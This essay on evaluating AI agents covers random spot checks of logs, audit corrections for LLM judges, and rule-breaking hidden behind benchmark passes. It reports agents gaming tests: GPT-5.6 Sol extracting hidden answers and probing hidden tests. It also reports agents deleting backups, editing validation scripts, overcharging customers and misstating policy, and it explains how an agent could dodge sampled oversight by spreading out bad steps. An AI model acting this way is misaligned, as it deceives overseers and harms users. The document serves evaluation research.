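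If the expert has only a 50 per cent chance of recognising each bad step she reads, her chance of catching at least one drops from 34.5 to 18.6 per cent with 40 steps from the whole record, and from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent with 40 steps from the risky group. Even if she read all 400 steps, she would overlook the deletion half the time. Her errors may also not be random. If she doesn't know what the script is for, she will probably misjudge all 3 edits.

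Graders can't judge some steps because the log is incomplete. Under IAASA's rule, an auditor must count an item as an error if she can't check it, for example because the documents are lost, and has no suitable alternative. Qin and colleagues left undecidable checklist items out of their scores, but the auditor's rule is safer for deciding whether to accept the work.

The expert also needs to know that the list she samples from is complete. A random sample from OpenAI's first collection of Hugging Face records, which held only about 30 per cent of the agents' activity, would have represented only that part. *BLINDSPOT* offers a partial safeguard by recording a digital fingerprint of the environment before and after each step, then replaying the episode and checking that the fingerprints match. This would expose many missing or altered steps, but it requires an environment that can be replayed,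 which a company's live database usually can't be.

Finally, the agent must not be able to predict which steps will be checked. If it knew that the expert would read every tenth step starting from the fourth, it could take harmful actions in the steps between. The simplest protection is to draw the sample after the agent has stopped. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) similarly keeps its checkpoints and lists of violations hidden until the episode is over. Predictable checks would be even riskier during training, when an agent can learn over many attempts which steps go unchecked.

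An agent can also lower the odds of being caught, without predicting which steps will be checked, by spreading its work over more steps. If the migration agent had taken 4,000 steps, with the same 4 bad ones among them, a sample of 40 would include a bad step only 3.9 per cent of the time. An agent might do this by accident because it works in very small steps. To keep the same chance of catching a few bad steps, a reviewer therefore has to read roughly the same share of each record rather than a fixed number of steps.

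### Where steps differ from invoices

An auditor can usually decide whether an invoice is correct from the invoice and its supporting documents, but whether a step in an agent's record is acceptable may depend on what came before it. Suppose the agent reads a confidential customer list in step 50 and sends a file to an outside contractor in step 300. It has permission to do both, but the file contains the list. Neither step looks wrong on its own, so the number of bad steps, D, is zero, and the formula doesn't apply.

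The expert would probably need to see both steps. With 40 random steps out of 400, she draws both only about 1 per cent of the time (40/400 × 39/399). Sampling segments raises this to 10 per cent if both steps are in the same segment, but she sees both less than 1 per cent of the time if they are in different ones. Drawing more steps from the risky group doesn't solve the problem, because the first step only reads a file and so wouldn't count as risky.

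The PCAOB tells auditors to treat two or more controls as a single procedure when they work only in combination. An expert grading an agent's episode could similarly sample chains of steps instead of single steps. For each file the agent sent out, software could trace the earlier steps that supplied its contents, and the expert would judge the whole chain. But somebody has to decide which connections to trace, and the software will miss any that the log doesn't show.

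The deletion has to be compared only with the closing report, which the expert can always read before her sample, whichever steps she draws.

The expert can't find omissions by reading the agent's steps, however many she reads. The PCAOB explains that an auditor can't discover missing invoices by checking the ones in the books. It recommends drawing the sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as shipping documents when checking for unrecorded sales. In the earlier scoring example, agent A never loaded the payment records, so there was no faulty loading step to sample. If the expert had instead taken a few payments from the old database and looked for them in the new one, she would have noticed at once that they were missing.

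The same method could have exposed the edited script. If 1 in 20 customer records was damaged in the migration, comparing 60 random records from the old database with their new versions would find at least one damaged record about 95 per cent of the time. Because she would be sampling the final state rather than the agent's steps, she would learn that the data were bad but not why.

The biggest difference is in how much a single error matters. Auditors mostly want to know whether errors add up to an amount that would matter to someone relying on the accounts, and one small wrong invoice usually doesn't. Errors in accounts can also be fairly common. In a study described by the National Academies, the median error rate was 2.4 per cent among 55 sets of customer debts and 15.4 per cent among 26 sets of inventory records. The researchers had chosen sets with many errors, so typical rates are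 probably lower. At 15.4 per cent, a sample of 100 would contain about 15 errors, enough to estimate a rate. The migration's worst fault is a single step, which a random sample could miss.

### Common faults and single rare ones

Random spot checks work best when a developer wants to know how often an agent does something. Suppose an expert checks 40 random steps from a 400-step record and finds that 8 were unnecessary. She can estimate that 20 per cent of all the steps were unnecessary, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. She can conclude that the agent wastes a lot of effort without reading the other 360 steps.

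Reading 10 random steps in each of 100 episodes would take her about 17 hours, compared with 670 hours for every record in full. With the same 20 per cent rate, the margin of error would be between 2 and 3 points if the steps were independent, but it would be somewhat wider in practice because an agent that gets stuck may waste many steps in the same episode. A developer can also use such expert reviews to correct the average score from a cheaper model judge.

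Spot checks of whole records can help in the same way. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a collection of agent records with labels on the steps where an attacker's hidden instructions took control. Its builders didn't trust their automatic screening, so they read 1,200 records in full, 200 from each of six categories. They found labelling errors in about 5 of them (about 0.4 per cent). An inspection of an earlier draft had found that fewer than 1 in 10 of the labels for attacked steps were correct. Checking three of those labels at random would have revealed the problem more than 99 per cent of the time.

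An expert can also find more faulty episodes by spreading her reading over several of them, if each contains several bad steps. Suppose ten episodes all have faults like the migration's, and the expert has 400 minutes. If she reads one record in full, she finds one faulty episode. If she reads 40 random steps in each, she finds between three and four on average. This advantage disappears if each episode has only one bad step, because she then finds one on average either way.

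Random spot checks work worst when the expert is looking for a single deletion in a single episode, because she has to read almost the whole record to be confident that her sample includes it. Unless she can narrow the search, for example by having software list every deletion, she would do better to spend another 20 minutes reading all 400 steps than to stop at 380.

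## Correcting a cheap grader with a few expert reviews

An expert can read only a small part of a hundred long episodes, while a model judge could grade them all for about $82 at the prices in *OSWorld-Pro*. The judge is less reliable, but a developer who wants to know how often an agent does acceptable work can have the judge grade every episode, have experts review a random few, and use the disagreements between the experts and the judge to correct the judge's total. Hidden tests or a milestone score could replace the judge as the cheap grader.

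In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) says that evaluators usually measure how well an LLM judge agrees with experts on a convenient sample, decide that it is good enough, and from then on report only the judge's grades. Kim instead treats the experts' grades as the quantity to estimate and uses the judge's grades as a cheap aid.

### Correcting with fixed error rates

The simplest correction uses the judge's catch rate, c, and the share of good episodes that it wrongly rejects, f. If g is the true share of good episodes, the judge accepts a share

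a = g(1 − f) + (1 − g)(1 − c).

Solving for g gives

g = (a + c − 1) / (c − f).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening for disease. In the earlier table of 1,000 episodes, the grader accepted 88.5 per cent of all episodes, caught 70 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the good ones. The formula gives 0.585 / 0.65, or 90 per cent, which is the true share of good episodes.

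This correction is appealing because experts need to measure c and f only once, and the developer can then correct the scores of every later agent without more expert reviews. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind and argues that it stays unbiased on new material under a "mild and realistic" assumption about the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the judge's verdict must depend only on whether the work is correct, not, for example, on which model produced it.

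### When the judge's errors depend on the record

This assumption is doubtful for agents, because a judge may recognise success less reliably in a long record than in a short one. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of faulty episodes whatever their length, but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good episodes with short records and 40 per cent of those with long ones. Experts measure its errors on an equal mix of short and long records and find a catch rate of c = 0.90 and a false rejection rate of f = 0.225. The developer then uses these figures for two agents, one that works in few steps and one that works in many.

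| | Truly good | Judge accepts | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C, short records | 60% | 61% | 76% |
| Agent D, long records | 70% | 45% | 52% |

Agent D is better, but the judge ranks it lower, and the correction widens the gap. This can happen even when the judge isn't told which agent it is grading, because the agents produce different records.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of the error. If c₀ and f₀ are the rates that the experts measured, and c and f are the judge's actual rates on this agent's records, then with enough data the corrected score is wrong by

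[g(f₀ − f) + (1 − g)(c₀ − c)] / (c₀ − f₀).

For agent C this is 0.6 × 0.175 / 0.675, or about 16 percentage points too high. Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably fix this. Voting favors the verdict the judge gives most often on each record, whether or not it is right, so the bias may grow or shrink.

The denominator, c − f, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that rejects good and faulty work equally often, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler found a large mismatch on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, where one judge's c − f was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In this case study, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident but wrong ranking. The judge was grading single answers rather than agent episodes, but long records give a judge more ways to go wrong.

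### Adding weighted expert corrections

An evaluator can avoid measuring error rates by having experts review a random sample of the episodes she wants to score. She takes the judge's average grade across all the episodes and subtracts the average amount by which its grades exceeded the experts' in the sample. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples it gives more precise estimates than the fixed correction, even when the fixed correction's assumptions hold.

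If some episodes have a better chance of review than others, the corrections need weights. The general method is *augmented inverse-probability weighting*, which statisticians developed in the 1990s for studies with missing data. Here the missing data are the expert grades that nobody had time to produce. For N episodes the estimate is

ĝ = (1/N) Σ [m_i + (R_i / π_i)(Y_i − m_i)].

Y_i is the expert's grade for episode i, 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The prediction m_i can be the judge's own grade, or a probability that accounts for the length of the record and other features. R_i is 1 if an expert reviewed the episode and 0 if not, and π_i is the chance that an expert would review it. The evaluator starts with the prediction for every episode. For each reviewed episode, she subtracts the prediction from the expert's grade, divides the difference by the chance of review, and adds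 the result to the prediction. Then she averages over all the episodes.

Dividing by π_i makes each reviewed episode stand in for similar unreviewed ones. An episode contributes m_i + (Y_i − m_i)/π_i with probability π_i, and m_i otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore m_i + (Y_i − m_i), which is Y_i. Because the prediction m_i cancels, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

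This works only if the evaluator gives every episode a known, nonzero chance of expert review and never uses an expert's grade to predict the grade of that same episode. To improve the predictions with expert grades, she can divide the episodes into groups and predict the grades in each group using only expert grades from the others.

### Ten episodes by hand

This example uses ten invented episodes to show the arithmetic. Long records are harder for the judge to grade, so the evaluator gives each long episode a 1 in 2 chance of review and each short one a 1 in 3 chance. The evaluator draws a random number separately for each episode, and the draws select episodes 2, 5, 7 and 9.

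| Episode | Record | Judge's grade | Chance of review | Expert's grade | Correction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | short | 1 | 1/3 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | short | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | short | 1 | 1/3 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | short | 1 | 1/3 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | short | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | short | 1 | 1/3 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | long | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| 8 | long | 0 | 1/2 | – | 0 | 0 |
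| 9 | long | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | long | 1 | 1/2 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 8 | | | −2 | 6 |

The judge accepted 8 of the 10 episodes. The expert disagreed about episode 7, which has a long record. Long records had a 1/2 chance of review, so her correction is (0 − 1) / (1/2), or −2. Adding this to the judge's 8 gives an estimate of 6 good episodes in 10. Without the weights, the evaluator would have subtracted one disagreement in four reviews, or 25 percentage points, from the judge's 80 per cent and estimated 55 per cent, which gives the long records too much influence.

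Suppose a full investigation of all ten episodes would also have found episode 3 faulty and episode 8 good. The true total is 7. Over many random draws, episode 7 adds a correction of −2 half the time, episode 3 adds −3 a third of the time, and episode 8 adds +2 half the time. These corrections average −1, −1 and +1, so on average they lower the judge's total of 8 to the true total of 7.

A single estimate can be far off, though. It ranges from 3 to 10 depending on which episodes the expert reviews, with a standard deviation of 2 episodes, or 20 percentage points. With 1,000 episodes of the same kind and about 400 reviews, the standard deviation would fall to 2 points.

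### How many reviews the judge saves

How many expert reviews the judge saves depends on how well it predicts the experts' grades. Kim measures this by R², the share of the variation in expert grades that the judge's grades explain. If R² is 0.70 and the judge grades 2,000 episodes, 65 expert reviews give the same precision as 200 expert reviews without the judge. Having the judge grade more episodes helps little, because matching that precision always takes at least 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60, expert reviews.

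An R² of 0.70 is hard to reach when most episodes are good. The grader in the table of 1,000 episodes judged 925 correctly, but its R² is only about 0.37, because accepting every episode would have been correct for 900 of them. An evaluator using this grader would still need at least 125 reviews to match the precision of 200 reviews without it.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that with very few reviews, the corrected estimate is sometimes less accurate than one from the expert grades alone, and its software requires at least 15 reviewed items. A refined version of the correction multiplies the judge's contribution by a number between 0 and 1, which the software estimates from the data. This number is close to 0 for a useless judge. In large samples, this weighting prevents the judge from making the estimate less precise.

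Reviewing more episodes where the judge is weak also helps, but only a little. In one of Kim's examples, the judge grades 500 items of a kind it predicts well (R² of 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts poorly (R² of 0.3). The best plan has experts review 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in all. Reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 101 reviews by the same formula. A badly chosen plan, with most reviews on the items the judge predicts well, takes 195. An evaluator who doesn't know where her judge is weak therefore loses little by giving every episode an equal chance of review.

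### Simulated agents and simulated judges

Ameur and colleagues compared the methods on what they call a semi-synthetic benchmark of four agents, and repeated the simulation 250 times. They gave the fixed correction an advantage by supplying the judge's exact average error rates, so all of the correction's remaining error came from applying those averages to agents with different records.

| | Fixed correction | Random audit, equal chances | Random audit, more reviews where the judge is unsure |
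|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bias for any agent | 0.245 | below 0.003 | below 0.003 |
| Average error | 0.168 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| How often a 95% interval contained the truth | 1.6% | 93.9% | 95.0% |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a bias of 0.245 means one agent's estimated success rate was off by 24.5 percentage points on average. The fixed correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts, while both audits usually did.

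One fix is to measure the judge's errors separately for each kind of record. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided records into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. They used a group's error rates only if experts had labelled at least five good and five faulty episodes in it. The groups that qualified covered 21 per cent of the new agents' episodes with 600 labels, and 80 per cent with 4,800. The average error fell from 0.188 to 0.077 as the number of labels grew. Auditing a random 12 per cent of the new agents' own episodes kept the average error at or below 0.020. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many episodes were audited, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels.

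They also tried to do without experts by combining three judges. If the judges' mistakes are independent, their pattern of agreement reveals how accurate each one is. The average error rose to 0.034 as the simulated judges shared more of their mistakes, whereas an audit of 10 per cent of the episodes kept it below 0.010.

Even a proper audit can mislead an evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops when they look decisive. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every episode, it contained the true value at every check in only 53.5 per cent of simulated runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5 per cent of runs, but were wider.

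The figure of 0.245 comes from these simulations, and a different set of agents and judges would give a different figure. The proof that the weighted estimate is unbiased doesn't depend on the simulations. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol still needs testing on real agents with working model judges. They also cite an analysis of real web-agent records in which judges recognised fewer successes as the records got longer, but they didn't rerun it.

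### An audit of rule-breaking

Two audits of real episodes used the same kind of weighting. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models security tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated rule, such as a ban on changing who owns a support ticket. The agents produced 1,440 episodes under such rules. In 227, the agent handed over the secret text, which proved it had broken the rule. A model judge read the other 1,213 records, flagged 331 as violations and cleared 882.

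An expert then reviewed 50 of the flagged records and 50 of the cleared ones without knowing the judge's verdicts. The expert found violations in 36 of the flagged records and none of the cleared ones, so the judge had missed no violations in the sample but had wrongly flagged 14 records.

Each reviewed flag stands for 331/50, or 6.6, flagged episodes, so the 14 wrong flags represent about 93 of the 331, leaving about 238 real violations. Each cleared record in the sample stands for 17.6 cleared episodes. With these weights, the judge correctly cleared 882 of about 975 episodes without a violation, or 90.5 per cent. The unweighted figure is 50 of 64, or 78 per cent, because the sample had a much larger share of flagged records than the full set.

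The perfect catch rate is much less certain than it looks. If the expert had found a single violation among the 50 cleared records reviewed, the estimated number of violations would have risen by almost 18. By the exact version of the rule of three, finding none is compatible with as many as 49 missed violations among all 882 cleared records, which would put the judge's catch rate at about 83 per cent. All 36 caught violations came from the flagged records, which were nearly three times as likely to be reviewed as the cleared ones, so it would be a mistake to treat the 36 as a simple random sample and conclude that the catch rate is at least 92 per cent.

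The audit also provides a real example of error rates that don't carry over from one set of records to another. On an earlier set of 100 records, labelled by five people, the same judge correctly cleared only 17 of the 26 episodes without a violation, or 65 per cent. Applying that rate to the 1,213 new records would give a negative estimate of the number of violations. The earlier set was small and its labels came from a majority vote, so the difference in error rates may not be due entirely to the judge.

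Caldwell and colleagues then corrected each model's score with the same audited rates. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of episodes that kept to the rules from 34.4 to 38.1 per cent, and Trinity Large Thinking's from 86.7 to 95.6 per cent. But the judge may err more on some models' records than on others, which is the problem Ameur and colleagues describe. The audit covered 50 flags for eight models, about six each, which is too few to check whether this happened. Caldwell and colleagues sensibly present the adjusted scores as a secondary analysis.

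### An audit of training examples

*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to choose records for training an agent that operates desktop software. Records that scored at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 were accepted. For each of 16 applications, three people who couldn't see the scores then graded 30 accepted and 30 rejected records.

Human reviewers confirmed 475 of the 480 accepted records as full successes and rated the other 5 as partial successes. They also rated 25 of the 480 rejected records as full successes. Shi and colleagues weighted each application by its real acceptance rate and found that the judge agreed with the reviewers 97.0 per cent of the time. The weighted figures also imply a true success rate of about 55 per cent. The judge accepted about 53 per cent, so it was slightly too strict.

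Shi and colleagues describe 1.0 per cent as an upper bound on wrong acceptances, but it is the rate in their sample. If the 480 records are a simple random sample, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 2.2 per cent. For an application with no wrong acceptances among its 30 records, the limit is nearly 10 per cent. This is still a strong result for the judge, but the episodes were short, with a limit of 60 steps, so it may not hold for records like the migration's.

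### Single episodes and shared mistakes

Neither audit shows whether the judge graded a particular unreviewed record correctly. In the ten-episode example, the evaluator learns that about 6 episodes were good, but she has only the judge's grades for episodes 3 and 8, and both are wrong. The contribution of −1 for episode 7 makes sense only as part of the total, not as a grade for that episode. A company that has ordered one migration has no average to correct. It can use the method to decide how far to trust the judge in general, but not to find out whether its backups still exist.

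The experts' mistakes also carry over into the estimate. The fallible expert described earlier would reject 125 of 1,000 episodes when only 100 were faulty, so as she reviewed more episodes, the corrected estimate would approach 12.5 per cent faulty instead of 10. If both she and the judge accepted every migration with an altered validation script, they would never disagree about one, and the correction for those episodes would be zero. Reviewing more episodes in the same way would make the estimate more precise without removing either error. An evaluator who suspects that the experts and the judge miss the same faults should use the time the judge saves to investigate each sampled episode more thoroughly.

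## How often a correct result hides a shortcut or a broken rule

Grading by the end product works well if agents rarely reach correct results by unacceptable means. A company might tolerate one such case in a thousand accepted episodes, but probably not one in four. How often this happens depends on the agent, the task and how strictly the evaluator defines "unacceptable".

### Correct databases and broken policies

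Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured the share for agents that handle customer service for an airline and an online shop. They used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which another language model plays the customer and a written policy sets out what the agent may do. Passing depends mainly on whether the agent leaves the database in the right state. Agents built on GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 attempted each task four times.

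Cao and colleagues call an attempt a *corrupt success* if it passes the benchmark even though the agent broke a rule or misled the customer. To find these cases, they used GPT-5 as a judge. It read each whole record, along with the policy and the expected solution, and compared four pairs of items.

| What the judge compared | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| The policy and the agent's actions | The customer's chosen payment method fails, and the agent uses another without asking |
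| The policy and what the agent says about it | The agent describes a 48-hour free cancellation period that doesn't exist |
| The data the agent retrieved and what it tells the customer | A flight leaves at 11 p.m., and the agent says 5 p.m. |
| What the agent says it does and what it does | The agent agrees to transfer the customer to a colleague and never does |

The judge also decided whether the agent had respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Each of the six checks gives a 1 or a 0. The final score is the benchmark's own 1 or 0 multiplied by all six, so an episode that fails any check scores 0.

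| Agent and tasks | Passed the benchmark | Passed with no violation | Share of passes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The effect on consistency is even larger. GPT-5 passed 58 per cent of the shop's tasks in all four attempts, but the share drops to 24 per cent when only passes without a violation count. Kimi's share fell from 31 to 4 per cent, and Mistral's from 46 to 3 per cent.

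The stricter score also reverses a ranking. On the shop's tasks, Mistral beats Kimi 68 to 61 per cent on the benchmark's own score but loses 16 to 27 per cent once violations count. Errors by the judge probably don't explain the reversal, because Kimi would still lead by about 30 to 21 per cent if the judge had wrongly rejected a tenth of the passes it threw out. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) similarly reports that agents with about the same accuracy differed considerably once a model judge checked their records for wasted steps and unsupported claims.

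### False statements and unauthorised acts

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats every violation as equally serious. A wrong statement about baggage may do no harm, while an unauthorised payment costs the customer money. They read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and sorted the errors, so readers can separate harmless errors from harmful ones.

| Share of each agent's errors | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral |
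|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated the policy or the data | 35% | 65% | 55% |
| Broke the policy in an action or decision | 35% | 30% | 24% |
| Said one thing and did another | 19% | 2% | 15% |
| Ignored the customer's wishes or question | 11% | 2% | 6% |

Across the three agents, just over half the errors were false statements about the policy or the data. The published figures imply about 200 airline attempts per agent. On that basis, an estimated 11 per cent of GPT-5's passes, 15 per cent of Kimi's and 29 per cent of Mistral's involved an action or decision that breached policy. A company that cared only about unauthorised acts would start from these estimates instead of 27 to 78 per cent. The rate of unauthorised acts would be lower still, because these estimates also count offers that the agent never carried out and needless transfers to a human colleague.

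These rates cover only acts in attempts that passed the benchmark. A forbidden change to the database would usually make the final state differ from the target, so the attempt would already have failed.

In the clearest case of financial harm, a customer asked the Mistral agent to upgrade a ticket. The agent quoted a price difference of $69 without looking up the fares, and the customer agreed. The upgrade then took $209 from the customer's gift card. The attempt passed because the ticket, the passenger, the bags and the payment method matched the target.

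Cao and colleagues also say the agent invented its figure of $131 for the old price, because the booking record showed a payment of $161. This is doubtful, since the new fare of $340 minus $131 is exactly the $209 charged, so $131 may well have been the old fare. They write that the customer left believing the upgrade had cost $69, but in their transcript the agent states the $209 afterwards. The agent still had no consent for the larger charge. But a reader can evidently misjudge details even in a conversation of about 30 messages.

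### How far to trust the 27 to 78 per cent

The researchers read the 131 airline cases and confirmed 124 of them, about 95 per cent. In a separate random sample of 150 of the judge's findings, they confirmed 89 per cent. Both checks mainly tested whether the violations the judge reported were real, so they provide little evidence about violations it missed. This gap matters because the judge, GPT-5, was also the best-performing agent, and any leniency towards its own records would produce missed violations rather than false reports.

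Some of the errors came from the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes agreed to a proposal and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not act. In one case, the GPT-5 agent correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket and offered to book a new flight for $186, and the customer accepted as the conversation ended. The task's designers had not thought of a new booking, and the check allowed no change to the database, so the attempt passed only because the agent hadn't made the booking. The judge counted the missing booking as a broken promise. The case is still a corrupt success because the agent had earlier tried to transfer the customer to a colleague against her explicit wishes. But at least 4 of Mistral's 14 mismatches between words and actions also involved the simulator's end-of-conversation marker.

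The same flaw can hide a real failure. One customer wanted to move three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra. The Mistral agent quoted a new total of $1,197, but that was the price for one passenger, and the price for three was $3,591. The customer agreed, but the conversation ended before the agent changed anything. The attempt passed because the correct outcome was no change.

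How a violation is defined matters at least as much as these errors. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check its record against them. For one airline episode from τ²-bench, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its actions. The agent had cancelled the right two reservations and received a perfect score from the benchmark, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. The agent had made four subjective or overly polite remarks, had sent four messages that combined text to the customer with a tool call, and had not checked that the cancellations went through.

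The skipped check could matter if a cancellation failed silently, but few companies would reject the episode over a friendly remark. If breaking any rule makes a success corrupt, a longer list of rules will produce more corrupt successes. An expert might still accept some of these episodes, so a corrupt success is not always a false pass.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol that shows how much shortcuts can distort a score. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length here is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method that a horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can work alone for that long or that people can safely hand over every shorter task.

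METR fits a curve with two parameters to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k],

where P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR counted it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task didn't allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same standard setup, but did not publish the rate.

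| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

An invented example shows how a few attempts can make such a difference. Suppose a model attempts 6 tasks once each, and each task takes a person 16 hours. It solves 2 without cheating, cheats on 3 and fails 1. Its success rate is 2 in 6 if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 2 in 3 if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 5 in 6 if the evaluator counts cheating as success. With k = 1, the curve gives horizons of 8, 32 and 80 hours respectively. With k = 0.5, which makes the curve decline more slowly, the horizons are 4, 64 and 400 hours.

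METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. The highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is unlikely if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. The lowest figure depends on METR's ability to detect cheating, because an undetected cheat still counts as a success. But it may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

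With these tasks, METR's estimate would have been imprecise even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should narrow the intervals, but METR still has to decide how to count attempts in which the model cheated.

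The choice affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. METR believed the model was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other test scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

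### Whether the agent needed the answer it found

METR could see that GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted an answer, but that doesn't prove the model needed it. The same uncertainty applies to the coding agents that found the human programmer's solution online. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) tests for this with AcquaBench, which runs the same agent on the same question under three conditions. In the first, the agent can search only the material the benchmark is meant to provide. In the second, one source also contains a sentence with the correct answer. In the third, that sentence gives a plausible wrong answer instead.

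The third condition is needed to test whether success depended on the answer itself. If an agent does better with the correct answer than without it, the extra sentence might have helped in some other way, for example by drawing attention to a useful document. But if the agent succeeds with the correct answer and fails with the wrong one, it was relying on the answer.

Luo and Peng used 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each agent answered every question through four slightly different search interfaces, which gave 540 attempts per condition.

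| Model | No answer added | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The last two columns differ by 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points. This difference combines the benefit of a correct answer with the harm of a wrong one. For Llama, about 18 of the 25.9 points came from the benefit and 8 from the harm. The models also answered many questions correctly without any added answer, so an agent that finds an answer might still have solved the task without it.

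The added answers also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points without them but trailed by 0.6 points with them, a gap too small to show that the order had changed. The weaker model had been getting more questions wrong and so had more to gain from the added answers, which is how a leak can make two unequal agents look the same.

Luo and Peng then tried to detect the borrowed answers from the record. Their detector scores each source by multiplying the share of the question's words found in it by the share of the answer's words found in it, then uses the highest score. A source that contains both the question and its answer scores close to 1. When one source contained the whole answer, the detector scored a random success that used the added answer higher than a random honest success at least 92 per cent of the time.

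The detector failed when the researchers split the answer between two sources. In one example, the first source identified the person a film was dedicated to only by a code, and the second explained that the code stood for Sam Phillips. The two models tested still did 11.8 and 14.6 points better with the correct version than with the wrong one. But the detector gave the borrowed success the higher score only 38 per cent of the time for one model and 14 per cent for the other, worse than guessing. Luo and Peng had deliberately kept only questions on which no single source scored above 0.25, so the detector was almost bound to fail. The test shows that this kind of detector can miss borrowed answers, but not how often it does so in practice.

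### Which checks would have found these faults

A product check that covered the agent's messages as well as the database would have found several of the customer-service faults. The Kimi agent repeated the wrong departure time in its closing message, which a program could have compared with the flight data. The GPT-5 agent once wrote in a handover note to a human colleague that a customer was a Gold member, and anyone who compared the note with the customer's profile would have seen that it listed a regular membership. τ-bench can check what an agent communicates, but nobody had specified anything to check for the $209 upgrade.

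A grader needs the conversation to judge the upgrade, because the agreed price of $69 appears nowhere in the database. A milestone requiring the customer to confirm the actual amount before any payment could have caught the problem. A similar milestone for the payment method would have caught the Kimi agent, which in two cases switched to a gift card after the customer had chosen a certificate. Designers can be expected to think of requiring consent before payment, but they are less likely to anticipate that an agent will exploit a checkpoint, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with its intermediate submissions.

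Randomly checking single messages would rarely have exposed the problem with the upgrade, because an expert who read 4 of the conversation's roughly 32 messages would see both the $69 quote and the $209 charge only about 1 per cent of the time. But the conversations are short enough for her to read whole ones drawn at random. Ten randomly chosen passes would be enough to discover that the benchmark's score hides a common problem, since even at GPT-5's rate of 27 per cent, at least one of the ten would contain a violation 96 per cent of the time.

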